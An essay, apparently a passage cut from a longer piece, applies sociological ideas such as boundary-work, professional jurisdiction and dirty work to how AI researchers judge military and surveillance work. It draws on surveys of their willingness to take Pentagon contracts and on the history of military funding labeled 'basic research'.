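# How AI researchers separate acceptable work from stigmatized work, and what follows

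## Boundary-work, professions and stigma

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) develop methods that other people put to many uses. Programs that find tumors in scans and vehicles in drone footage work on much the same principles, and software that unlocks a phone by its owner's face can also pick one person out of a crowd. Techniques that can serve both civilian and military or harmful ends are usually called dual-use. Many AI researchers regard some of these uses, above all weapons and surveillance, as work that no decent colleague should do. Since 2018 they have pressed that view through open letters, boycotts and resignations. Others answer that armies and police forces will use AI in any case, so it is better for careful people to build it.

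Most of the disputed work is legal, so the line between acceptable and stigmatized work, and the consequences of crossing it, depend largely on what researchers will accept from one another. Sociologists have studied such lines for decades among scientists, lawyers, prison guards and slaughterhouse workers, and most of their vocabulary also applies to AI research.

### How scientists mark off science

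Philosophers have not agreed on a test that separates science from everything else. The best known is Karl Popper's, which counts a theory as scientific only if evidence could in principle refute it. People still sort science from non-science routinely, as when school administrators put chemistry on the timetable but not alchemy, or journal editors reject manuscripts as unscientific. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, the sociologist Thomas Gieryn (1983) sought to explain this everyday sorting, which he called boundary-work. Scientists do boundary-work when they attribute selected characteristics to science (to its practitioners, methods, stock of knowledge, values or organization) to build a social boundary that excludes some other activity.

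The word "selected" is important in that definition, as the case of John Tyndall shows. Tyndall, a physicist who lectured at the Royal Institution in London in the later nineteenth century, wanted money and university posts for science at a time when Britain offered little of either. The Church and the engineers both stood in his way. He distinguished science from religion by describing it as useful and empirical, with theories checked against observed facts. But many Britons credited engineers with the steam engine and the telegraph, so he distinguished science from engineering by describing it as theoretical and worth having for its own sake, like Homer's *Iliad*. Gieryn does not call him a hypocrite, since science is both practical and theoretical, and Tyndall's interests guided which aspect he emphasized to each audience. An AI researcher who describes one project differently to a funder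 and to a critic may likewise believe both descriptions.

Gieryn found that members of a profession use boundary-work for three purposes. The first is to expand their authority into areas that another occupation claims, as Tyndall did. The second is to keep authority and resources for themselves, by labeling rivals inside the field "pseudo" or "amateur". The third is to protect their autonomy, by blaming outsiders for the consequences of the profession's work.

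His example of shutting out a rival comes from Edinburgh in the early nineteenth century. Phrenologists held that each mental faculty has its own organ in the brain, and that the bumps on a skull reveal a person's character. Their leading Scottish advocate, George Combe, kept a popular reputation as a scientist until at least 1820. The city's anatomists and their allies attacked his religious ambitions, his vague theories and his habit of bypassing experts to appeal to lay audiences. When the philosopher William Hamilton ran experiments that contradicted a claim of Combe's about the cerebellum, Combe replied that phrenology was an "estimative" science, not an exact one. He failed to get a chair at the university, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science would not let him form a phrenological section. The anatomists had posts and reputations to protect, but they were also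 right that the bumps on a skull don't reveal character. A boundary can be correct even when the people drawing it act out of self-interest, which is relevant now that critics of face-analysis software call it phrenology.

### Producing knowledge and using it

The case of protecting autonomy bears most directly on military work. In 1982 officials in the Reagan administration feared that American research was helping the Soviet Union build up its forces, and they wanted tighter control over what scientists could publish and whom they could talk to. The National Academy of Sciences, which advises the US government, convened a panel of people from science, industry and government. The panel opposed most of the proposed controls in its report, *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982).

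As Gieryn reconstructs the argument, the panel first distinguished university research from technology. Universities produce knowledge as an end in itself and publish theory and findings, while a foreign army needs the know-how and "recipes" from which a factory can make hardware. The panel agreed that the Soviet Union had obtained a good deal of American military technology, but mostly through legal equipment purchases, espionage, illegal trade and resale by third parties. Open science accounted for a very small part. The panel therefore argued that controls on publication would miss the main channels and do harm, because scientists would avoid militarily sensitive topics and critics would be slower to catch mistakes.

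The panel at first kept research separate from its military use, but it connected the two when it turned to what the country should do instead of imposing controls. It argued that American technological leadership rests on a scientific foundation, so the government would gain more from "security by accomplishment" than from secrecy. It added that federal funding of universities had leveled off, in constant dollars, about fifteen years earlier. Gieryn observes that the panel clearly separated basic from applied science when opposing controls, but blurred the line when reminding legislators what basic science is good for.

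The two positions are consistent, since basic knowledge can turn into weapons over time. But if a field takes credit for the military strength its research eventually makes possible, it is hard to see why it should carry none of the blame for how governments use that strength.

Gieryn's account is a little too neat, though. He quotes the panel's recommendation against restrictions on university research and stops before the qualifying words. In full, the recommendation protects university research "be it basic or applied", and it makes an exception for technology that meets four conditions at once:

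- The technology is developing rapidly, and the step from basic science to application is short.
- It has identifiable direct military applications, or it is dual-use and involves production techniques.
- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
- The United States is the only source, or the other friendly countries that could supply it guard it equally well.

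The National Academies panel expected few cases of this kind. Where the government had no good reason to classify such work, the panel proposed written agreements. A funding agency could keep nationals of designated countries off the project and have sixty days to ask for changes to a manuscript, but the university kept the right to publish. Although the panel relied on the word "basic" in its arguments, it left the word out of its rule, which depends on how close the research is to a weapon and who else could supply it. AI laboratories that take military money still tend to answer the easier question of whether a project is basic.

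The National Academies panel also saw that scientists were ending up closer to military applications than they had intended. Its introduction listed the trends behind the officials' alarm: military systems were drawing on newer science, a growing share of technology was dual-use, and commercial firms were funding much of the research for non-military purposes. These trends apply to AI at least as much as they did to microelectronics in 1982.

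### From bad science to wrong science

Tyndall and the anatomists argued about what counts as science. Scientists also argue about which science is morally acceptable to do, and drawing that line is called ethical boundary-work.

Steven Wainwright and colleagues developed the idea from interviews with fifteen embryonic stem cell scientists, whose field some people reject because it uses human embryos. *Justifying Euthanasia*, a later study of how veterinarians defend killing animals, reports that the stem cell scientists marked out an "ethical space" in which they could reflect on their work and justify it. The scientists did this partly by placing ethical judgment with public regulators rather than in the laboratory. The panel did something similar in 1982, but with the people who use the knowledge instead of regulators.

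In interviews, senior British scientists who experiment on animals drew similar boundaries between humans and other animals, between the good and less welcome effects of government regulation, and between the use of animals in medicine and in farming. Veterinarians employed in British laboratories distinguish the laboratory from the ordinary clinic. *Animal research, ethical boundary‐work, and the geographies of veterinary expertise* interprets this distinction, drawn in interviews, as a way to present the laboratory as a proper place for a vet to work, in a country that trusts vets and is uneasy about animal experiments. *Boundary Making and 'Good' Stem Cell Research (SCR) in Mainland China* extends Gieryn's concept of boundary-work to how Chinese stem cell scientists define good research practice.

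Interviews are good evidence of how scientists justify contested work but much weaker evidence of what they would refuse to do. The scientists in these studies were also mostly defending themselves, whereas AI researchers often use boundary-work against colleagues. Criticizing colleagues can also defend the field, since a researcher who condemns work on weapons implies, even if unintentionally, that the rest of the field is acceptable.

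### Four meanings of "illegitimate"

Someone who calls research illegitimate may mean that it is unscientific, immoral, unlawful or unsafe. People often make these charges together, but each can be true without the others.

Combe's phrenology was unscientific but lawful, and he put it to some humane uses. He lobbied successfully for programs to rehabilitate prisoners, arguing that prisons should prepare people for occupations that suited their innate capacities.

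People can object to research on moral grounds alone. Opponents of animal experiments, for example, consider them wrong even when the results are sound and the laboratory follows every regulation.

Days before an international symposium on optical engineering in San Diego in August 1982, US officials warned many of the speakers that their papers, though unclassified, might violate contracts or export regulations because Soviet and East European visitors would attend. Speakers withdrew over 150 of the 626 scheduled papers, according to the National Academies panel. The officials' concern was legal rather than scientific, and nobody thought it shameful to work on infrared optics.

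The same panel's gray area is an example of research that is unsafe but not otherwise objectionable. The panel had in mind work on large-scale integrated circuits, where a university project could lead directly to a manufacturing process with military uses. Such a project could be legal, respectable and good science, but its results could be dangerous in the wrong hands.

People who argue about AI switch between these meanings, which matters because each charge needs different evidence. Experiments can show whether a system works, a court can rule on its legality, and testing bears on its safety. Even when all the results are favorable, they don't settle whether anyone should build the system. Some critics of autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action, think better performance makes the moral objection stronger.

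### A field without a license

Established professions can turn a moral judgment into a rule and enforce it. In *The System of Professions*, Andrew Abbott compared professions in England, France and America over the nineteenth and twentieth centuries and treated them as a single system, in which occupations compete for control of the same work. A profession's recognized claim to control a kind of work, such as medicine's claim to surgery, is its jurisdiction. A surgeon who breaks the rules can lose her license, and nobody may operate without one.

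AI researchers don't need a license to train a model, publish a paper or take a job with an arms manufacturer, and no disciplinary body can bar them from the field. The Association for Computing Machinery, a large society for computer scientists, has a code of ethics and can expel members who break it, but an expelled member can go on doing the same work. People also enter the field from physics, statistics or linguistics, and some enter without a degree, so nobody could draw up an agreed list of who belongs.

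It is debatable whether AI researchers form a profession. Understanding Society's *The professions as an object of study* (2008) starts with clear cases, such as physicians and accountants, and moves on to landscapers, auto mechanics and tarot card readers, whom the term fits less clearly. AI researchers have expert knowledge comparable to that of physicians and accountants, but about as much formal control over who enters their field as the latter occupations.

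Doctors who agree not to perform a procedure can come close to stopping it, because the law bars everyone else from performing it. When AI researchers refuse a contract, anyone with the skill can still take it. The work may move to another firm, another country or a secret program, which is called relocation. The remaining sanctions are informal. Colleagues can withhold collaboration, invitations, job offers and respect, but this works only on people who want these things from those colleagues.

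Respect within a profession also depends on more than morality. Abbott argued in 1981 that professionals rank one another by purity, admiring colleagues who work with the profession's own abstract knowledge and looking down on those whose problems are still mixed up with clients' money, politics and private lives. *Work and honor in the law*, a study of prestige among lawyers, compares this thesis with the rival view that lawyers admire those who serve socially powerful clients.

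Applied to AI, the two theories make opposite predictions about military work. The client theory predicts prestige, because few clients are more powerful than the US Department of Defense. The purity theory predicts low standing for anyone who fits a known method to a customer's needs, whether the customer is an air force or an insurance company. Some of the disdain for military projects could therefore be theorists' usual disdain for applied work, justified on moral grounds. One test is whether the same colleagues think any better of an engineer who does applied work for an insurance company.

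### Dirty work and taint

The harshest judgments concern people more than projects. Stigma is a mark of discredit that attaches to people because of what they do or whom they work for, and the sociology of stigmatized jobs goes back to the American sociologist Everett Hughes, who taught for a semester in Frankfurt in 1948. *How our lives depend on dirty work* (McBain, 2021) relates that a German architect told Hughes how ashamed he was of the Nazi atrocities, then added that there had been a Jewish problem and "it had to be settled in some way". Hughes drew on such conversations in a 1962 essay, "Good People and Dirty Work", which focused on the respectable citizens who disapproved, kept their distance and let others do the work. The phrase "dirty work" can describe any unpleasant job, as the journalist Eyal Press (2021) points out, but social scientists use it for tasks that a society or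 profession wants done while looking down on the people who do them.

Blake Ashforth and Kreiner, in *Contextualizing Dirty Work*, distinguish three kinds of taint. Physical taint comes from contact with things like garbage, death or danger. Social taint comes from servile relationships or from clients who are themselves stigmatized. Moral taint comes from work that people consider sinful, deceptive or confrontational. Work on weapons software carries little or no physical taint, but it can carry moral taint because of what the software does and social taint because of who buys it. An accountant at a missile company faces only social taint.

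All three depend on the observer. A morgue attendant in one hospital took off his bloodstained gown before he entered the staff cafeteria, while surgeons often kept theirs on; the blood suggested death on his gown and rescue on theirs. Actors, shopkeepers and moneylenders were once morally suspect, and the recession of 2007–09 made investment bankers so. Ashforth and Kreiner add that a stigma needs only a critical mass of observers who share it, not unanimity. Occupations can also campaign against a stigma. American cosmetic surgeons gained respectability in the twentieth century by setting up credentialing organizations and joining the medical mainstream, and tattooists had some success with hygiene standards and a change of name to "tattoo artists". The standing of military AI could therefore rise or fall a long way with no change in the work itself.

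People in stigmatized jobs might be expected to think poorly of themselves, but research suggests that they mostly do not. In an earlier article, *How can you do it?*, Ashforth and Kreiner argue that this is because outside disapproval fosters a strong culture inside the group. Members reframe the work, recalibrate the standards by which they judge it, and refocus on the parts that nobody objects to. They also compare themselves with groups that make them look good and discount the views of outsiders. Engineers in a weapons laboratory might likewise say that they defend people, judge a precise strike better than a careless one, and concentrate on the interesting mathematics. The article's evidence comes from other occupations, but if these engineers do behave this way, open letters from university colleagues might bind them more closely together.

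### Whether well-paid engineers do dirty work

Press, who wrote a book on dirty work, would not apply the term to them at all. The dirty workers in his book include prison staff, slaughterhouse workers, oil-rig crews and the operators of military drones. Their work does substantial harm to others and damages the workers too, and society depends on it but doesn't want to hear much about it. One of these workers, Heather Linebaugh, joined the US Air Force to get out of her hometown and began analyzing drone imagery at a California base in 2008. She came to doubt that the strikes she watched were hitting the right targets. She cried in the bathroom at work and ground her teeth at night until a molar cracked, and she quit after three years. McBain reports that when she wrote about it in the *Guardian*, readers on the right called her a traitor and readers on the left called her a war criminal.

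In *How America Learned to Outsource Its Dirtiest Work to the Least Powerful*, Press told Jasmine Liu that bankers and technology workers may also do harmful things, but they can leave far more easily when the work troubles them. Their high salaries also make it easy to keep their self-respect, because Americans have always taken wealth as a sign of virtue. After the 2008 crash, leading bankers were indignant at the prospect of regulation, whereas a prison guard in the news might have felt shame. On this view, workers with less power bear more stigma and shame. Press had also spoken to engineers who exposed mass surveillance projects, but did not count them as dirty workers because they held enviable jobs.

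This is persuasive as an account of who suffers. An AI engineer at a defense company has little in common with Linebaugh, and a critic who describes the two in the same terms diminishes her suffering.

Part of Hughes's idea survives the objection, though. His central claim concerned the mandate, which has nothing to do with pay. Voters can want the protection that military AI promises, prefer not to know how it works, and think a little less of the people who build it. High-status work can also be tainted. Ashforth and Kreiner count defense attorneys and lobbyists among dirty workers, though they note that the taint takes away only some of their prestige. *Identity dynamics in occupational dirty work* likewise extends beyond the most intensely stigmatized occupations to a broader range of stigmatized work. AI research belongs somewhere in that range, since most of it is admired but a few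 of its uses are not.

The audience differs as well. Press has the general public in mind, and a good salary does impress them. But an engineer on a weapons project is most likely to meet disapproval from other AI researchers, who are much less impressed by a good salary because they earn one themselves.

Easy exit, the first of Press's two protections, also lets stigma change who does the work in a way it cannot in a prison or a slaughterhouse. Linebaugh's colleagues could not all resign in response to strangers with leaflets at the gate, but an engineer with three other offers can leave. The engineers who mind the work most will presumably leave first, so those who stay and those who replace the others will tend to mind it less. This sorting would happen whether or not the critics are right about the work.

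## What AI researchers say they would refuse to work on

The amount of sorting depends on how many AI researchers object to military work and which parts they object to. Since 2019, several teams have surveyed researchers, software engineers and students. These surveys are a better guide than protest letters, which only people who feel strongly write. Respondents mostly oppose machines that kill without human supervision, but many accept most other military uses of AI.

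### Closeness to killing

In 2019 a research team surveyed 524 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. Respondents rated three military applications from −2 (strongly oppose researchers working on them) to 2 (strongly support researchers working on them).

| Application | Mean support | Strongly opposed |
|---|---|---|
| Lethal autonomous weapons | −1.3 | 58% |
| Surveillance for intelligence | −0.3 | 20% |
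| Military logistics | 0.5 | 6% |

Logistics software that gets shells to the guns faster helps an army kill, but several people still make decisions between the software's output and anyone's death. An autonomous weapon kills without any human decision in between.

*"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020) reports an experiment that separated a project's purpose from its technique and its customer. The researchers, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group, emailed about 4,000 AI specialists at US companies between March and May 2020. Only 160 responded, so the percentages are rough.

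Each respondent read about one contract that their employer might bid for. Some contracts were for predicting extreme weather to help disaster relief, some were for augmented-reality headsets to make soldiers more effective in battle, and one was for back-office work. The Defense Department was always the customer, and every description mentioned "machine learning capabilities". Of the people who read about a US weather project, 86% were willing to work on it, compared with 42% (8 of 19) for a US headset project. The headset group was small, but average willingness was significantly higher for weather projects than for headset projects overall. Whether American allies took part made no significant difference.

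Respondents' reluctance extended to the headset, which is not a weapon. They were also less willing to do the back-office work than the weather forecasting, although office software harms no one. Part of the gap in willingness therefore reflects the appeal of disaster relief rather than an aversion to combat.

The RAND Corporation, a research organization that does much of its work for the US military, ran a larger survey of 1,178 software engineers from defense contractors, large Silicon Valley companies and leading computer science universities (Executive Gov, 2022). CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship* reports that 71% were uncomfortable with AI using lethal force unsupervised. Their comfort with other uses depended on how lethal and destructive the system was, how closely people oversaw it and how far it removed them from the battlefield.

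RAND's respondents were "overwhelmingly comfortable" with several protective and non-battlefield uses, including the use of force to intercept unmanned weapons. Software that shoots down a drone has to detect and track a moving target, much like software that attacks a person, but the engineers objected only to the second, because its target is human.

The public draws the line in much the same place. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, in January 2026. Support was higher for non-lethal than for lethal uses of AI, and it fell as machines took over more of the decision. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. An AI researcher who refuses to build such a weapon is therefore acting on a common moral view that requires no expertise.

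Foreign competition may affect the public and AI specialists differently. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) describes a Gallup poll of 3,128 US adults, in which 48% opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39% supported it. When asked to suppose that another country was building them, 53% supported developing American ones. Aiken and colleagues asked their AI specialists what would make them more willing to take Defense Department work. Among those who already felt positive about such work, 40% cited greater threats from foreign adversaries, compared with only 9% (3 of 33) of those who felt negative. The argument that a rival will build the weapons anyway seems to persuade few of the specialists recruiters most need to win over.

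### Conditions for working with the Pentagon

When asked in general terms about AI projects with Defense Department funding, 38% of the CSET respondents felt positive, nearly 40% were neutral and under a quarter felt negative. This is compatible with the strong opposition of 2019 because the question covered everything from payroll software to targeting, and the respondents were company employees rather than conference authors.

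Aiken and colleagues also asked for the most convincing reasons for and against such work. As reasons for it, about 65% mentioned doing good, often for their country, and 40% mentioned research and funding opportunities. As reasons against it, 59% mentioned doing harm, while others mentioned limits on publishing or bureaucracy. The study's title quotes one answer to each question.

Few respondents picked negative reactions from peers or low prestige from a list of downsides, but this may understate how much stigma deters people. Respondents may not notice how much colleagues influence them, or may prefer to present a decision as their own. The survey took place two years after Google employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to analyze drone footage. By then, some people who expected disapproval may already have avoided military projects without thinking of peers as the reason.

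Of the factors listed, respondents most often said that a possible global benefit, such as humanitarian relief, would make them more willing. A majority also said they would be more willing if the money paid only for basic research, and just over 40% chose defensive applications. The department had adopted ethical principles for AI in February 2020, but 67% of respondents were not at all familiar with them. After the survey offered a link to the principles, over half said the principles made no difference to their willingness, and almost everyone else said they were now more willing.

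People who had worked for an employer with Defense Department contracts felt more positive than people who had not, especially if they had worked on the projects themselves. Contact may have corrected their fears, or they may have taken the jobs because they minded less to begin with. The survey was taken at a single point in time, so the data don't show which explanation is right, but some answers suggest that people chose work according to their views. Among respondents whose concerns about the department had affected their careers, the most commonly reported effect was on where they worked or which projects they took on.

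### Whether opposition has softened

No published survey appears to have asked AI researchers the 2019 questions again, so change can't be measured directly. The closest substitute is a 2024 survey. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) analyzes its responses from 4,260 people who had published AI papers, most of them at universities or research organizations. The response rate was 7.6%. Asked how governments should change funding for different areas of AI, respondents clearly favored healthcare and education and showed "much weaker enthusiasm" for military AI.

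So researchers had not become enthusiastic about military work by the summer of 2024. But a question about budgets is weak evidence of stigma, because people can prefer spending on hospitals without minding that a colleague works for the air force. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked respondents for their biggest worry, only 0.2% of the answers concerned international competition or conflict. A few more answers may have concerned the military, since one example of "malicious use", the largest category at 10.6%, mentions armed forces.

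Two thirds of the 2024 respondents agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for their real-world impacts. In 2020, the CSET respondents ranked individual researchers and managers as less responsible for the harms of new AI than governments, companies and international bodies. The two answers are compatible if respondents took "the people who create AI systems" to mean companies, or colleagues other than themselves.

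More recent figures for students seem at first to show weaker opposition to military work. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States, and bases its main results on the 90 who were in their final year or had just graduated. Of these, 48% had no concern about their labor serving military purposes, while 30% were concerned or strongly concerned. Among men, 58% were unconcerned, compared with 30% of everyone else.

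Students looking for a first job differ from published researchers, however, and "military purposes" includes logistics, which the 2019 respondents supported on balance. A student who shared those researchers' opinions could therefore honestly report no concern. The figures are evidence that a broad taboo on military work is weak among new entrants, but not that it was ever stronger or that students would accept work on autonomous weapons.

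### Misjudging colleagues

A norm depends on both what people believe and what they think their colleagues believe. Abdalla and colleagues therefore asked students about the field's view as well as their own. They report that 30% of students were concerned about military use, but that respondents estimated only 17% of the field was. They conclude that students underestimate how much their peers care.

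The military figures are only weak evidence for this conclusion. Students seem to have chosen the statement that best represented the field's view, so 17% would be the share who described the field as concerned, not their average estimate of how many colleagues are. Since "no concern" was the most common personal answer, even a perfectly informed student could have chosen it for the field. The evidence is better on other issues. Only 21% of students had no concern about working for a company that damages the environment, but 37% thought the field had none. For mental health harms, the figures were 26% and 43%.

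Where people underestimate their peers' concern, they have reason to keep quiet. Suppose that 30% of a field objects to a project, but each objector believes the figure is 17%. An objector with nine colleagues drawn at random from the field would put the chance that none of them agrees with her at about 19%, when it is really about 4%. She would also expect a complaint to achieve less and hurt her more. If she says nothing, her colleagues will take her silence as evidence that nobody minds, and other objectors will reason the same way. Social psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. It can keep people from enforcing a norm that many of them hold. It also explains how one open letter can have a large effect, since the signatures show everyone at once how many others object.

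Engineers can also overestimate how much their colleagues object to military work. After 2018, journalists often described a rift between Silicon Valley and the Pentagon, and an engineer who relied on their coverage might have expected more hostility than the CSET survey found. That engineer might turn down a military project, or keep quiet about having worked on one, to satisfy colleagues who don't object.

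Respondents to the CSET survey largely agreed that their colleagues think alike about the implications of their work. The range of opinion in the same survey makes this unlikely to be true of the whole industry, but it could be true of individual teams if people end up working with others who share their views. Each team would then see its own attitude to military work as normal.

### Stated and observed refusal

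In the 2019 survey, 31% of respondents said they would resign or threaten to resign if their employer decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons. Far fewer people have resigned in practice. Thousands of Google employees signed the letter against Project Maven in 2018, but Aiken and colleagues count only "several" resignations. The protests of 2026 have followed a similar pattern so far. In February more than 100 Google workers sent a letter to the company's chief scientist, according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026). By October several people had resigned from Google DeepMind or were preparing to, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026). Biddle's *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (2026) describes the resignation of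 one research engineer, Sofia Liguori.

This comparison overstates the gap. The 31% includes people who would only threaten to leave, and respondents were imagining an employer that builds autonomous weapons, whereas Project Maven was not an autonomous weapon. A fairer test compares what the same people say and do. Abdalla and colleagues first asked students which companies they had applied to, then asked about their ethical concerns. Some had applied to companies linked to practices that worried them, such as military contracts or invasions of privacy. After the researchers showed these students examples, only 55% said they were less likely to apply.

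Students also ranked ethics last among the six criteria for choosing a job, with an average rank of 5.01, compared with 2.31 for pay. Many worried about finding any job, particularly in Canada. About a fifth of those who would not change their decision said that prestige and salary outweighed their concerns. Others expected the company to hire someone else if they did not take the job.

Students with concerns about military use often said that their willingness to work at a company depended on the team. One would have felt differently about a company that directly developed arms. Another said that a company's sale of cloud services to the military would not stop them from applying, but would be a factor in whether they accepted a job. Like the older respondents, these students object to work closely connected to killing, and a large company with many products nearly always has a team whose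 work they would find acceptable.

Working engineers describe a similar gap between their misgivings and their actions. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) summarizes a Norwegian study of 421 software developers. More than half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, but most would still ignore the problem when work put them in a compromising position.

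Part of the explanation is a lack of power. For *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) surveyed 115 people and interviewed 21, whose concerns included military uses and privacy. They found that insecure jobs and company incentives limited engineers' attempts to resolve their concerns, and that even relatively powerful engineers often failed. As Press points out, well-paid technology workers can leave more easily than prison guards, but being able to leave a company doesn't mean they can change what it does.

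Public resignations also don't include the most common form of refusal. Asked about one of the headset contracts, CSET respondents most often said they would avoid working on the project, and least often said they would resign, protest publicly or speak out publicly. Avoiding a project carries little risk for an engineer, and management may never notice. The work passes to a colleague who minds it less.

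Engineers also need to know they are doing military work in order to refuse it. Only 17% of the CSET respondents always knew who funded their projects. Just over half said they had ever worked for an organization with Defense Department contracts, and most of those were referring to a previous job. Yet according to contract records, 63% currently worked at a company that had held one at some point since 2015. Some of those contracts had probably ended, but it seems likely that many respondents didn't know their employer had worked for the Pentagon.

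## Military grants and the label "basic research"

Engineers at a large company may not know that the Pentagon pays for their project. University researchers usually do, because they apply for the grant themselves. Many still regard the work as ordinary science because it is basic research, which seeks general understanding, rather than applied research, which aims at a particular use. Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024), in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, call this the main moral distinction that researchers draw when deciding whether to accept military money.

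### The Mansfield Amendment

The US military has funded AI since the field's early years. J.C.R. Licklider, the first head of the computing office at the Pentagon's research agency (now DARPA), funded a large project at MIT and a similar one at Stanford, according to Defense Media Network. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) reports that the federal government provided the vast majority of university funds for computing research, and that most federal money for AI came from DARPA and other parts of the Defense Department.

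During the Vietnam War, Congress tried to limit military funding for basic research. *Public Law 91-121* (1969) barred the Department of Defense from funding any research without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". The rule became known as the Mansfield Amendment, after Senate majority leader Mike Mansfield.

Some campus researchers who had described their work as "pure" now had to call it militarily relevant to keep their grants. Physics Today reported that they feared having to defend the new description to militant students. Other researchers welcomed the prospect of less military influence.

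The 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act disqualified few basic research projects from military funding. The Harvard Crimson's *Bill in Congress Could Cut Back Research Grants* (1969) said the bill could end most Defense Department grants at Harvard but probably wouldn't. The following year, the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, checked the results. Its *Implementation Of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act* reported that the armed services reviewed about 6,600 basic research projects and disqualified 434, which accounted for about 2% of that year's basic research money. The Navy dropped a 14-year study of tooth decay, and the Air Force dropped a study of the whistling swan.

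Officials told the auditors that nearly any project could count as relevant if someone used "the proper phrases". Reviewers also disagreed about the same projects. In one Air Force review, 88 astronomy projects failed the relevance test, but a senior official reinstated 73 of them because the research might help with communications and surveillance.

DARPA disqualified no projects. Its director said he had already steered its research toward defense before the law passed, which may be true. But the auditors questioned several projects, including a plan to spend nearly $9.6 million on computer tools for behavioral scientists.

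In May 1970 the House voted to drop the strict rule for the next fiscal year, as Physics Today's *Confusion Mounts Over Section 203* reported. That October Congress adopted weaker wording, recorded in Justia's *2019 US Code* (2019), which requires only that research have a "potential relationship" to a military function in the opinion of the Secretary of Defense. Science for the People's *Resurgent Militarism in Academia*, written from the critics' side, says that some military work did leave the universities for a time. AI as a whole kept growing through the 1970s, according to Communications of the ACM's *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*.

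### Who decides what counts as basic

The sociologist Steve Hoffman watched AI researchers argue over the label "basic research" in two neighboring laboratories at a private university in the American Midwest. For *Thinking science with thinking machines* (2015), he attended more than 200 meetings and demonstrations between 2004 and 2007 and interviewed every member.

One laboratory built programs that reason by analogy and relied mostly on federal grants, many of them from DARPA and the Navy. Its members kept basic and applied work apart and put basic work first, which Hoffman calls partitioning. The other laboratory built search software and sought ties with companies, including the arms manufacturer Northrop Grumman. Its members often put applied work first, arguing that researchers learn more from a system in real use than from theory. Hoffman calls this flipping. At other times they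 denied any difference between the two kinds of work, which he calls collapsing.

A staff researcher whom Hoffman calls Donald had once worked on a DARPA-funded planning system for the Air Force. Donald considered the work basic research because it involved discovery, but DARPA's reviewers considered it too applied and ended the funding. He complained that the agency kept wavering between wild ideas and products it could easily sell to the military.

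Donald's later boss, the head of the first laboratory, told his team never to write code just for a DARPA demonstration. He called this "evil", and everyone laughed. He meant that it produces bad software. In the conversations Hoffman quotes, researchers worry that applied work will spoil their science, and nobody uses the distinction between basic and applied research to ask what the military should have. This looks more like the professional purity that Abbott described than a moral boundary.

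The second laboratory mocked the distinction but relied on it when money was at stake. It moved promising software into a separate campus unit that handled patents and marketing, so that a doctoral student could work on a product while remaining a student. The head of the laboratory was also the unit's director of research.

Hoffman concludes that the boundary has real effects, since it ended Donald's project, but that no fixed property of the research determines which side a project falls on. Two laboratories are too few to show how common these habits are, but his account matches what the auditors found in 1970. When a project is labeled "basic", somebody with influence over it has accepted that description, but the work may still be close to a weapon.

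### What the Pentagon asks for

Widder and colleagues studied the Defense Department's calls for grant applications. They downloaded 46,175 grant calls from a government database, kept the 9,292 that came from the department, and reduced these to 7,187 PDF documents from late 2007 to late 2023. They used software to search and group the documents, then read selected calls closely. Their method shows what officials wrote in particular programs but not how often they wrote it.

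Officials often described research as basic and military in the same document. The 2024 call for the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship invited "blue sky" research and defined basic research as research done without a specific application in mind. It also required a link to long-term national security needs and listed training students for the defense workforce among its aims. An Army call addressed to historically Black colleges sought research on lidar, which measures distance with lasers, and mentioned that it could support "field artillery targeting".

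Widder and colleagues argue that the label "basic research" gives researchers moral cover while the rest of the grant call steers them toward military problems. Some of the battlefield language may be there only because the law requires a potential military use. This is a limited defense of the researchers, because the requirement means an official has judged the work potentially useful to the armed forces, whatever the researchers think of it.

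The team also noticed a pattern they call "one small problem", in which officials praise the progress of a technique, name one remaining obstacle, and offer money to remove it. A 2021 call credited reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, with "dramatic success" at games such as chess and Go, but questioned whether it would work on practical problems. In 2017 and 2018, by contrast, officials complained of the "crippling fragility" of deep learning, the training of large neural networks, and several calls forbade applicants to use it. After about 2020, officials treated the military use of deep learning as inevitable while listing many of the same flaws.

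Most research funders, including those who pay for cancer research, justify the next grant by praising existing work and then pointing out a gap. That pattern alone is therefore poor evidence of militarism. It matters more who chose the obstacle. A researcher who makes image recognition work in fog has solved a general problem, but if the Army chose the fog, the vehicles and the measure of success, she has also solved the Army's problem.

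Universities have financial reasons not to look closely at how military research is labeled. Carnegie Mellon, a leading university for AI, gets 42% of its research money from the Defense Department. Widder and colleagues report that its computer science school separates "weapons" from "non-weapons" research, and has classified Crusher, an autonomous tactical vehicle, as "non-weapons" because the university did not mount weapons on it.

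### Satisfying the funder and the department

Researchers can also change the problem to suit themselves. Möllers's *The Mundane Politics of 'Security Research'* follows a German group with government funding to develop "smart" video surveillance. The software was supposed to recognize dangerous behavior and alert a guard. The group had 25 to 30 members, about half of them from universities. The government wanted a marketable product, while the doctoral students needed dissertations that their departments would respect.

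Möllers calls their solution tailoring. In forward tailoring, researchers present work on a problem they already like as a solution to the funder's problem. Kai, a computer science student, worked on cameras that arrange themselves to cover as much space as possible, a version of a well-known geometry problem. He admitted that a central system with a well-protected core would have been cheaper, but it was "not as interesting as a research topic". He opposed state surveillance and said he would not much like it if the system worked.

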